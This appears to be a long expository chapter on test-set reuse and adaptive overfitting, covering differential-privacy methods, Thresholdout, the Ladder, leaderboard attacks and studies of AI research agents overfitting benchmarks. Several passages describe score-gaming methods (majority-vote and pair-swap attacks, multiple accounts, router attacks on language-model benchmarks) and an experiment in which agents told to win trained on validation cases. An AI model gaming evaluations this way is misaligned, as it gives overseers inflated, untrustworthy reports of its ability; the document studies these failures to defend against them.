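In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues proved that noise protects against every possible strategy. They used differential privacy, which researchers had developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure with random output is differentially private if changing any one record changes the probability of each possible output by no more than a small factor. Here the records are test cases. Anything a developer makes from differentially private scores is also differentially private, so the next version would have been almost as likely if any one test case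 had been different. Because that version depends so little on each case, its score on the test set stays close to its true score.

If the noise in each score is independent, the combined privacy loss from k scores grows only about as fast as √k. The number of cases needed therefore also grows with √k, so n cases can support about n² queries.

Dwork and colleagues also found a method for answering exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes that describe each case. A third method is fast and needs data in proportion to the number of rounds of adaptivity. A team that submits 100 versions together before seeing any of their scores uses only one round, so submitting in batches reduces the data this method needs.

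Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no computationally efficient method with n cases can accurately answer more than about n² queries if the questioner chooses them adaptively. A query here asks for the population average of any yes/no property of a case, such as whether a system passes it. Hardt and Ullman (2014) had earlier proved a limit of about n³ in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*. Adding noise makes it possible to answer nearly n² queries, so the limit can't be lowered further, except by logarithmic factors.

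Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reverse. It also requires that the cases have enough attributes for the number of possible cases to grow faster than any power of n. Otherwise the test set would soon contain nearly every possible case in the right proportions, and every answer would be accurate. For cases with on the order of n² attributes, Steinke and Ullman proved a similar limit that holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

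The proof relies on a powerful questioner, who knows the population the cases come from and encrypts the queries so that the method can evaluate them only on the cases it holds. The questioner uses a fingerprinting code to work out from the answers which cases those are, then asks a query for which they are unrepresentative. Publishers can use the same kind of code to mark copies of a film and trace pirates who mix several copies together.

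A developer who knew the population that well could calculate true scores without a test, so the result does not predict what happens in ordinary development. It rules out a fast method that is safe for every user and every sequence of queries. To get past this limit, the test's owner has to refuse some queries or give less information than a score.

### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced an algorithm called Thresholdout, which reveals held-out information only when the developers need a correction. They have full use of a training set. The owner keeps the held-out set and chooses a threshold T, an amount of noise, and a budget B. When the developers submit a version, the algorithm takes these steps:

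1. If the budget is used up, it gives no answer.
2. It calculates the version's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. It compares the difference between them with T, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is within the noisy threshold, it returns the training score, which the developers could have calculated themselves.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score plus noise, subtracts one from B, and draws new noise for the threshold.

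Suppose T is 4 points. If a version scores 83% on the training set and 82% on the held-out set, the developers will almost certainly get the reply "83%", provided the noise is small. They learn only that the two scores are close. If another version scores 95% on the training set and 81% on the held-out set, they get a figure near 81% and use up one of their remaining corrections. The noise in the threshold prevents them from finding the exact point at which the reply switches, which would reveal the held-out score.

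The number of held-out cases required grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, and with roughly the square root of the budget B once B is large. Developers can therefore make a huge number of queries as long as few of them count against the budget. The training set only supplies a first guess at the score, so a set of visible validation cases would work as well when nobody can score a language model on its training data.

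Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data in which the attributes had no real relationship to the labels. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each, gave each point one of two labels at random, and split the points evenly into a training set and a held-out set. A simulated analyst then used a common method to build a classifier. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and at least as strongly as one standard deviation of chance variation. From these, the analyst combined the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set.

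The classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out set didn't reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it 10,000 times to choose attributes. When the analyst could use the held-out set only through Thresholdout, with the threshold T set to 4 points, there was essentially no overfitting to it. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to about 4 points, because the algorithm returns the training score whenever the two scores are that close.

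An algorithm that hid everything could also achieve this, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label. The best possible classifier on such data is right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

### Releasing only pass or fail

SparseValidate, a second algorithm in the same paper, applies the bit-counting argument directly. Developers may ask any yes/no question about the held-out set, such as whether a version's held-out score is more than 4 points below its training score. The owner limits the total number of questions and sets a much lower limit on the number of yes answers.

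A thousand unrestricted yes/no answers would be 1,000 bits, and on 1,000 cases the bound would be 59 points, too loose to be useful. If at most three of the answers can be yes, only about 167 million sequences are possible. That corresponds to 27 bits and lowers the bound to 10.6 points, because an answer that everyone expected reveals almost nothing.

In this example a yes means a version failed validation, so the developers use up the budget by proposing bad versions. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, objected that most new ideas are bad, and that Thresholdout has the same weakness. They reversed the rule so that passes use up the budget instead. The owner says only whether a version passed, and the developers stop after k passes. If each check would wrongly pass a bad version with probability p, the probability of any wrong pass in s attempts is at most s^k × p.

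For k = 1, this is the ordinary union bound, as if the team had fixed all s versions in advance. The replies are all the same until the first pass, so the team could have planned from the start what to try after each failure.

Many teams can build a large enough test set. Suppose a version passes if it scores at least 5 points above a required level, and the team wants at most a 5% risk of ever passing a version whose true score is below that level. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,520 cases for 100 attempts and one pass, and 1,980 for 1,000 attempts and one pass. Allowing three passes in 100 attempts raises the requirement to 3,360, so allowing more passes adds far more cases than allowing more attempts. However, the team never learns how close a failed version came to passing, and a version whose true score is exactly 5 points above the required level will fail about half the time.

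Researchers have begun to apply this accounting to AI systems that improve themselves. In *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026), a coding agent proposes changes to its stored skills and keeps those that pass a validation set. Only accepted changes alter the agent, so the guarantee depends on limiting how many changes the agent accepts.

### The Ladder

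Organisers of machine-learning competitions cannot report only a pass or fail, because contestants want to see a score, so Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for them. The leaderboard shows each contestant's best score so far. When a contestant submits a new entry, the algorithm checks whether it beats that score by more than a fixed step, η. If it does, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the old score stays. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 81%, a submission that scores 81.6% changes nothing, while one that scores 82.7% appears as 83%.

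With a step of η, a contestant's displayed score can rise at most about 1/η times, since it cannot exceed 100%. The whole history of k submissions can therefore be described by recording which ones raised the score and to what value, which takes about (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. The bit-counting formula then gives an error from adaptation of about √(log(k)/(ηn)), ignoring smaller terms. A larger step reduces this error but makes the displayed scores coarser. The two effects balance when η is about (log(k)/n)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the same order.

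The error again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. But because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for ordinary sampling error. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can have an error of smaller order than √(log(k)/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. They left open whether the gap between the two rates can be closed.

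For their experiments they used a version that sets its own step, showing a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They adapted the majority-vote attack to it by combining only the lists that set a new record. In the simulated competition with 4,000 public answers, where the attack had fooled an ordinary leaderboard, the Ladder's score was no higher than the luckiest random list would get anyway. Among 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight on average set a new record, so the attacker has a handful of useful lists to combine instead of hundreds.

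They also replayed a real photo-quality prediction contest from Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. The contest had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. Kaggle calculates a public ranking during a contest from one part of the test set, in this case 3,600 cases, and a final ranking from the rest, in this case 8,400. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the final ranking and three changed places on the public one, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

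The contest shows that honest contestants lose little when the Ladder withholds small improvements. It cannot show that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there was little overfitting to prevent, as the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public cases than on the final ones.

Zheng exploited a weakness in the version that sets its own step. The attacker submits a list of answers that is half 1s and half 0s, then submits it again with a 1 and a 0 swapped. The two lists differ in only two answers, so the standard error of the difference is tiny. If both changes are correct, the improvement exceeds that error and the leaderboard shows the new score. Repeating this lets the attacker work out the answers pair by pair, but a fixed step blocks the attack.

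Hiding the scores and publishing only exact ranks does not help either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and watches which account ranks higher.

### What the guarantees cost

The formulas above mostly give rates of growth, and the constants they leave out can be very large. Suppose a team uses Thresholdout for 1,000 queries, at most 10 of which draw on the budget, and wants answers within 5 points at 95% confidence. With the constants in the published theorem, it would need about 69 million held-out cases, while a new test set for every query would take 2.1 million in total. On these terms, Thresholdout needs fewer cases only beyond about 30,000 queries.

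Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 held-out cases. But at that size the theorem guarantees nothing useful, so the team is relying on the simulation.

The Ladder has the same problem. Zheng estimated that an error of 1 point requires roughly a million cases, more than most competitions have, and that estimate leaves out constants and logarithms. With the constants from Zheng's proof and 1,000 submissions, the requirement is about 15 million cases. For 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the same proof guarantees an error of at most 17 points, compared with 3.6 points for versions fixed in advance. In the attack on 4,000 answers, the Ladder's error was far smaller than the guaranteed maximum.

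Teams that build AI agents often work with much smaller sets. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving agents automatically. In line with the theory, the agents that propose changes never see the held-out cases, and the program that coordinates them reads only the overall pass rate. The largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. After one round of optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, which the paper presents as evidence that the improvement was general. But a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases amounts to two cases, and Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 31 points on a set of that size, even for a single version with no adaptation. The other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, which the paper acknowledges can reveal little beyond gross failure.

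### More accounts, more rankings, more users

The Ladder's guarantee applies to one contestant with one account. If a contestant has M accounts, the Ladder tracks a separate best score for each and reveals a separate series of improvements. Zheng showed that the error bound then grows to the order of (M log(k)/n)^(1/3). A contestant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, rounded to the step, so the Ladder no longer offers any protection. Blum and Hardt suggested running a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of each contestant, which would remove the need to know who owns which account.

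Multiple rankings cause a similar problem. Blum and Hardt had suggested that reused tests may often hold up well because developers react only to clear improvements over the best result so far, as if the benchmark used the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examined whether this protection remains when a benchmark reports several criteria, such as different tasks, safety and cost, and users can weight them as they like. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under another weighting, so many more submissions reveal information about the test set.

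They proved that for any fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows with log(k). But when the number of criteria is proportional to log(k), the required size grows with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive queries. A fairly small number of criteria can therefore remove the Ladder's advantage.

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker submitted random "routers", each of which sends every question to one of two existing models, and built a final router by majority vote. Under one kind of feedback, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record; under the other, it saw a router's task scores unless an earlier router was at least as good on every task. In the table, the gap is the largest difference between the best scores on the reused and the held-out cases, at the 90th percentile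 of the trials. A false winner is a router that came first against the original models on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Gap, overall records only (points) | Gap, task scores (points) | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
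| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

Even with the restricted feedback, the attacker often took first place undeservedly, and with the task scores this was nearly certain. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench, slightly more than all the teams in the photograph contest made together, and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development encounters this weakness. An automated search that tries thousands of variants would be more likely to encounter it than a human team.

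All users of a public benchmark share one budget of test-set queries. If one group publishes a score and another builds on the method behind it, the second group's query depends on the first group's result. In the theory, all the users must therefore count as a single developer who has seen every published score.

Separate groups can consult the same test set more times in total than a single group can. In one setting, Hubis and colleagues calculated that ten steps by one developer require about 100,000 cases, while five steps each by two developers who do not share results require 71,000.

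SWE-bench Verified has 500 cases and 134 public entries. If developers had chosen all 134 systems before seeing any scores, every score would be within 9.3 points of the true score, with 95% confidence. If each entry could depend on all the earlier scores, the bit-counting bound is 91 points, which is too wide to be useful. The true bound is even looser, because the public results also show which cases each system solved, and developers can run the tests privately as often as they like. The bound describes the worst case, so it is not evidence that the published scores are wrong.

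### Information that leaves by another route

All these budgets count only the replies to queries. If a developer sees the cases themselves, or if the cases turn up in a system's training data, rounding the scores or adding noise to them will not help. Hubis and colleagues therefore separate labellers from developers, and explicitly assume that labellers do not email developers the test set. They also assume that the population of cases stays the same over time. A well-protected test set can still produce misleading results if users' requests have changed since it was collected.

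Coding agents make the separation harder to maintain, because they can search for information that nobody gave them. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent repeatedly edited a forecasting method, checked its score, and kept or reversed the change. The held-out data were economic figures for 2017 to 2025. An agent with internet access could have downloaded such figures without querying the test set. The researcher assembled the held-out data only after the agent had finished its search, so the file was not in the agent's working directory during the search. The paper also recommends cutting off internet access and restricting which files the agent can open.

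## How much overfitting has reuse caused in practice?

The first researchers who measured overfitting from reuse on real benchmarks and contests found far less than the theoretical worst case, in which a heavily reused test becomes worthless.

A speech-recognition contest on Kaggle received 24,263 submissions, and its public ranking scored them on only 3,171 cases. On 3,171 yes/no questions, the majority-vote attack could use 24,263 random submissions to reach a public score of almost 99%. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the contest's public scores with the final ones, which came from hidden cases. In the actual contest, the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the hidden cases than on the public ones.

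### New pictures for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures, and a model has to name what each picture shows. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has ordinary photographs in a thousand classes. By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and 10,000 for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

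The team tried to match the old images as closely as possible. The creators of CIFAR-10 had picked images from a larger collection sorted by search keyword, so the team traced the keywords of those images and drew new ones in the same proportions. The most common keyword for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber", so a set of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher labelled the new images, as students had done for the original set, and another checked them, as the original researchers had. They removed near-duplicates of old images and ran no classifier on the new set until it was complete. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr, chose photographs from a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling task.

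Every classifier scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

### Splitting a drop into three parts

A lower score on new cases can have several causes, and Recht and colleagues separated them with an identity. Written for scores, it is

old score − new score = (old score − true score on the old population) + (true score on the old population − true score on the new population) + (true score on the new population − new score).

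The first bracket is the adaptivity gap plus any luck in the original draw of cases. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new cases come from a slightly harder or easier population, for instance because the new labellers were more willing to accept unclear pictures. The third is the sampling error of the new test.

With 10,000 new pictures, the 95% interval is at most 1 point either way, so sampling error cannot explain an 11-point drop. The remaining explanations are that the model was adapted to the old test set or that the new pictures are harder, and we cannot tell from one model's drop how much each contributed.

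Recht and colleagues therefore looked at how the drop varied between models. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so if tuning inflated scores, they should have the largest adaptivity gaps. Suppose a new model leads an older one by 5 points on the old test, and 2 of those points come from adaptation to that test. On new pictures of the same difficulty, its lead would shrink to 3 points, so each point gained on the old test would correspond to 0.6 points on the new one.

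The gaps between models instead grew on the new tests. On CIFAR-10, a model's new score was about 1.69 times its old score minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it was 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points. The 95% intervals for the two slopes were 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. In the 2018 study, the best model's lead over a standard network called a ResNet grew from 4 points on the old pictures to 8 on the new ones.

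A slope above 1 may look odd, but harder pictures can produce it without any other cause. A model that passes 98% of the cases has few borderline ones to lose, whereas a model that passes 86% has many. Recht and colleagues sketched a model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and both lie on the scale of a normal distribution. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, every classifier slips by the same distance v along the normal curve:

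new score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − v),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a score into a position on the curve. The table applies this formula to five of the CIFAR-10 models, with v set to 0.45 to fit them.

| CIFAR-10 model | Old score | New score, measured | New score, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| An early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
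| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| The best model of 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

A single shift in difficulty accounts for all five scores to within half a point. If adaptation had grown along with accuracy, the later models would have scored below the prediction, but the best one did not. The fit is slightly worse on ImageNet, where the shift that fits AlexNet, a network from 2012, predicts 73.7% for the best model, which scored 72.2%. This 1.5-point gap could come from adaptation, or the new photographs could vary slightly more in difficulty than the old ones.

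Recht and colleagues showed how much the choice of photographs affects ImageNet scores by building three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in the average share of workers who had agreed that a photograph showed its class. With 93% agreement, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. With 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and with 73% they scored 11.8 points lower. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range of scores among all the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet.

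The main results use the set with 73% average agreement because that is close to the original photographs' 71%. By this measure the two sets should have been about equally easy, so average agreement doesn't explain the drop. Noise in the measure may help explain it. As few as ten workers judged each photograph, and raw Flickr results contain more unsuitable pictures than the finished ImageNet does. If seven of ten workers accept a Flickr photograph, it is therefore more likely to be an unclear picture accepted by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score.

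This method cannot detect adaptation that raises every model's score by the same amount. If years of tuning had added 5 points to every score, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues wrote that researchers would need a second test set, drawn at random from the same population as the first, to rule this out.

### 120 contests

Kaggle contests have such a second set, because the organisers usually split the test cases at random between a public ranking and a final, private one. With a random split, both sets come from the same distribution, so a difference between the public and private scores can only come from adaptation to the public cases or from chance.

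Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Thirty-four of them used plain accuracy as the score. They plotted each submission's private score against its public score, and in all but one of these contests, the points lay close to the line where the two are equal. The largest contest had 35,247 submissions.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so they also looked at the top tenth of submissions by public score. In two of the four largest contests, the public and private scores still matched. In the other two, the private scores were about a point higher than the public scores for speech recognition and about a point lower for predicting insurance purchases.

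A finer test did find signs of adaptation. The researchers calculated how often a random split of a submission's mistakes would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempts, which had had no feedback, and adaptation would produce that pattern. However, on tests with a hundred thousand cases or more, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also assumes each submission had its own random split, but they all shared one, and many were probably near-copies of each other.

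In five of the 34 contests, public scores averaged more than about 2 points above private ones. One, on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, had not split its cases at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. A third had only 90 public cases, and the last two had only 209 and 100 private ones. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as flawed and suggested 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

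Setting aside the contest with the faulty split is fair. But theory predicts overfitting when a test set is very small, so excluding such contests means that the reassuring result applies only to contests with large test sets. Well-known tests such as HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified are far smaller than the suggested minimum.

The other 86 contests used measures for which only overall scores were available. Their results looked much the same, but the researchers couldn't calculate error bars for them.

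Kaggle contestants also have a reason to avoid overfitting, because they know that hidden cases will decide the prize. A contestant who tunes too closely to the public score drops in the final ranking. Developers who compete on a public benchmark have no such reason, because the visible score is the one that gets them attention.

### Explanations, and how well each holds up

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse did so little damage. Mania and colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that competing models make mostly the same mistakes. When models agree on most cases, chance raises or lowers their scores together, so picking the highest scorer inflates the result very little. They found that image classifiers of the time were highly similar, and that this similarity allowed a test set to be reused for longer, both in theory and in experiments.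 Similar models can still differ in accuracy, by up to 15 points if they agree on 85% of cases. High accuracy also limits the damage, because chance affects high scores less. The standard error of a 97% score is less than half that of an 80% score on the same number of cases.

The explanation fits CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks shared many errors. It fits Kaggle less obviously, since contestants used many kinds of model. Those models may still have made similar predictions, because many contestants probably relied on the same few software libraries. Mania and colleagues left open whether their finding extends beyond image classification.

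A second proposed explanation is that having many possible answers can limit overfitting. A random guess is right half the time on a yes/no question, but with a thousand possible labels it is almost always wrong, so its score gives an attacker little information. This makes the worst case milder on ImageNet than on a yes/no test, but it cannot be the main reason, because 40 of the Kaggle contests used a measure designed for yes/no predictions and also showed little overfitting.

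Ordinary researchers also don't behave like attackers. They may in effect follow the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggested. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied what they called natural analysts, whose next step depends mostly on their latest results or stays close to their starting point. In theory, such analysts overfit less than an adversary who exploits every earlier answer. This is hard to test on people, because nobody can rerun ten years of research with different habits. Recht and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their results gave little reason to prefer one explanation to another.

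### Can the winning method fit in 32 tokens?

The most thoroughly tested explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the resulting model can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. By the description-length argument, a model that someone could rebuild from a few words cannot depend on many details of the test set.

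AI agents make the idea testable, because a new agent knows nothing of an earlier one's work beyond what its instructions contain. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used three agents, all running a Claude Opus model:

1. An explorer developed a model for up to several hundred rounds. It saw a validation score after each round but never the validation cases.
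2. A compressor read the explorer's records and described the method in at most 32 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. A reproducer built a model from that description and the training data. It had no access to the validation set, its scores or the explorer's code.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising images and training small language models. The researchers repeated the second and third steps every time the explorer set a new record, which gave 41 checkpoints. A reproduction counted as a success if its validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. Of the 41 reproductions, 38 succeeded, and the failures were two checkpoints on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Doubling the description to 64 tokens did not change the number of successes.

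On all eight tasks, the explorer's validation scores also stayed close to its scores on a separate held-out set, a more direct sign that little overfitting had occurred.

A margin of 5% is generous for accurate models, though. On the film-review task, the agents reached about 94%, and reproducers that received no description scored 91%. On the census task, the agents reached about 82%, and reproducers without a description scored 79%. Both sets of reproducers would have passed, so we can learn almost nothing from the success count on these two tasks about what the 32 tokens conveyed.

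Two other tasks provide better evidence. On synthetic gene data, reproducers without a description scored 62%, while agents with validation feedback reached about 75%. All four short descriptions passed. On the language-modelling task, the explorer's method differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. Reproductions held up with descriptions of 16 tokens and became clearly worse at 8, when the compressor had to leave out the batch size and other settings.

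The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the experimental result. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 cases and 6 points on 50,000. The bound treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, but hardly any describe a sensible way to train a model. It also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, with three runs per task, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded those that saw full scores. Three runs are too few to show small differences, but hiding the scores clearly did little harm. Most useful changes were probably large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer.

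This restriction gives a much better guarantee, which applies to the explorer's own model. The team fixed a budget of 50 attempts and seven improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 cases, this count limits the error in the seventh record-setting model's score to 4.7 points at 95% confidence. A sharper calculation for accurate classifiers lowers the limit to about 2.5 points.

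### Making the agents overfit on purpose

If the explanation is right, a gain that comes from details of the validation set should be lost in a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorer agents to maximise validation performance by any means and let them read the validation cases. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels for the agents to memorise.

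The explorers responded by training on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. New reproducers, this time with 128-token descriptions, did more than 5% worse than the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The test therefore flagged every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

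The test's usefulness in practice would depend on how common overfitting is. In the experiment, 86% of the alarms were correct, but more than a third of the checkpoints were overfitted. If only 5% had been overfitted, about 36% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

The overfitting in this experiment was also crude. An agent that trains on the validation cases gains an advantage that depends on having those cases, which the reproducer did not have. With margins of 5% and 10%, the test would miss an agent that never sees the cases but gains a point or two by choosing among hundreds of scores. The test is good at detecting agents that exploit the validation data, but it cannot prove that a small improvement is real.

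The model hardly overfitted when it saw only scores, but the same model overfitted badly when it was given the cases and told to win. Because the researchers changed both the access and the instruction, the result does not show which change mattered more. In both experiments, the researchers also assumed that the model had not seen the validation cases during training, but they could not be certain of this for public datasets.

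### A warning from automated search

MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle contests, appeared to contradict these results. An AI agent builds models for each contest and can earn a bronze, silver or gold medal, depending on where its submission would have ranked among the human contestants. The agent picks its final submission by a validation score that it calculates from the training data, and it never sees the test score while it works.

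Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied four such agents on 22 of the contests. When they let each agent search as usual but picked its final submission by test score instead of validation score, the share of attempts that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the agents, using the test score throughout the search brought no further gain, so these agents had already found good solutions and only failed to choose them.

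The 9 to 13 points are better read as an upper limit on what a perfect method of choosing could gain from the same search than as the amount of overfitting. If someone picks the highest test score among many submissions, part of the gain is luck on the test cases. In the earlier example of 20 equally good versions, choosing by test score would raise the score by 6 points even though none had overfitted. Medals exaggerate the effect further, because scores near the top of a Kaggle ranking are close together and a small change can move a submission past a medal threshold.

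The change over time is better evidence that overfitting did harm. As one of the agents searched for 24 hours, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, but its real medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly, so the agent was choosing solutions that scored better in validation without being better.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study with several of the same researchers, traced most of the decline to how the agents scored themselves. In the earlier work, the agents had calculated their own validation scores and often used a different split of the data for each solution. *AIRA2* first reproduced the decline under those conditions on 30 of the contests. It then fixed a single split for the whole search, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission. A separate program did the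 scoring, and the agents saw only the score from the part that guided the search, never the answers.

The decline disappeared under the new procedure. The researchers measured results by percentile rank, the share of human contestants that the agent's submission would have beaten. They attribute gains of 13 points at 24 hours and 18 points at 72 hours to the new procedure, though the averages in their results table imply gains of 15 and 20 points. Agents that scored themselves gained nothing from the extra two days, while those under the new procedure kept improving.

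Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the cause was noise in the evaluation, not memorisation of the data. Their best evidence comes from the 10% of cases that guided the search. If the agents had overfitted to those cases, using them to choose the final submission should have given clearly worse results than using the untouched 10%, but the difference was marginal. Choosing by the test score itself would have added only about 4 points, and part of that gain would again be luck.

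The distinction between noise and overfitting is partly one of terminology. An agent that keeps the solution with the luckiest split gets an inflated score, just like a team that keeps the luckiest of 20 versions. A fixed split helps because similar solutions then face the same cases, so luck affects their scores in similar ways. Mania and colleagues described this protection for image classifiers. When each solution has its own split, two nearly identical solutions can get quite different scores, and the search picks the higher one.

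Outright errors can do even more harm. In one case, a bug in an agent's scoring code gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which made further search useless. A separate scoring program also rules out that kind of error. The new procedure introduced the fixed split, outside scoring and hidden answers together, so the study does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), another controlled comparison, found mild overfitting from the start. It ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, three times each, for 324 runs of 100 steps. The agents saw only validation results, and the benchmark's software ran the test once, at the end. On a scale where 1 is the full range of a task's measure, the agents improved on the starting code by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045.

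That gap was between 13% and 30% of the improvement, depending on the agent. The true inflation was probably smaller, because Zou and colleagues also counted gaps in runs where the test result was better than the validation result. Agents with larger gaps did not do significantly worse in the end.

Since then, agents have also kept improving with longer searches on MLE-bench itself. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in 57 of the 75 contests (76%) in a single run with 48 hours per contest. Its medal rate was still rising with more time, so the levelling-off that Toledo and colleagues observed was not a fixed limit of automated search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues still warn that true overfitting may appear once agents have much more computing power.

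### Which conditions separate mild from severe

The information developers receive from an evaluation matters more than how often they use it. Kaggle contestants who received only scores made tens of thousands of submissions with little harm, whereas Bertran's explorers did serious harm within a single run once they had the cases themselves. Tools meant to help developers can also reveal answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents improved a program that identifies verses in recordings of Quran recitation, and the report on each failure at first printed the expected verse. A higher score could therefore come from a better program or from more memorised answers. For their second study, the researchers removed the answers from the report and set aside 107 recordings that the agents never saw.

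The next condition is whether all candidates face the same cases and none marks its own work. In AIRA2, equally capable agents got different results with and without this arrangement, and the gap was larger than most gaps between competing agents.

Overfitting tends to be milder on larger tests, as the theory predicts. Most of the tests that held up well had thousands of cases or more, while several of the worst Kaggle contests had one or two hundred. A large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025), summarised by Bertran and colleagues, also found that overfitting to the validation set is common when programs tune a model's settings automatically. It was usually mild, but sometimes so severe that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

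Finally, a test can stop being held out when developers use its results to improve an agent between runs. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports that its developers saw the MLE-bench test grades after each round of development and used them to guide the next. It counts the best medal recorded for each contest over the whole project, and warns that the resulting rate does not estimate how the finished agent would do in one attempt. MLE-bench's official ranking and the comparison in *Pro² Agent* both exclude submissions that used feedback from the test set, but this rule depends on developers disclosing what they looked at.

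## What changes when test questions reach the training data?

A query budget limits what developers can learn about a test set from its scores, but it offers no protection once they or their model have seen the test cases. On 1,000 yes/no questions, the majority-vote attack needs about 4,200 submissions to reach 95%, whereas someone with the answer key can score 100% on the first. A larger test does not help if its full answer key has leaked.

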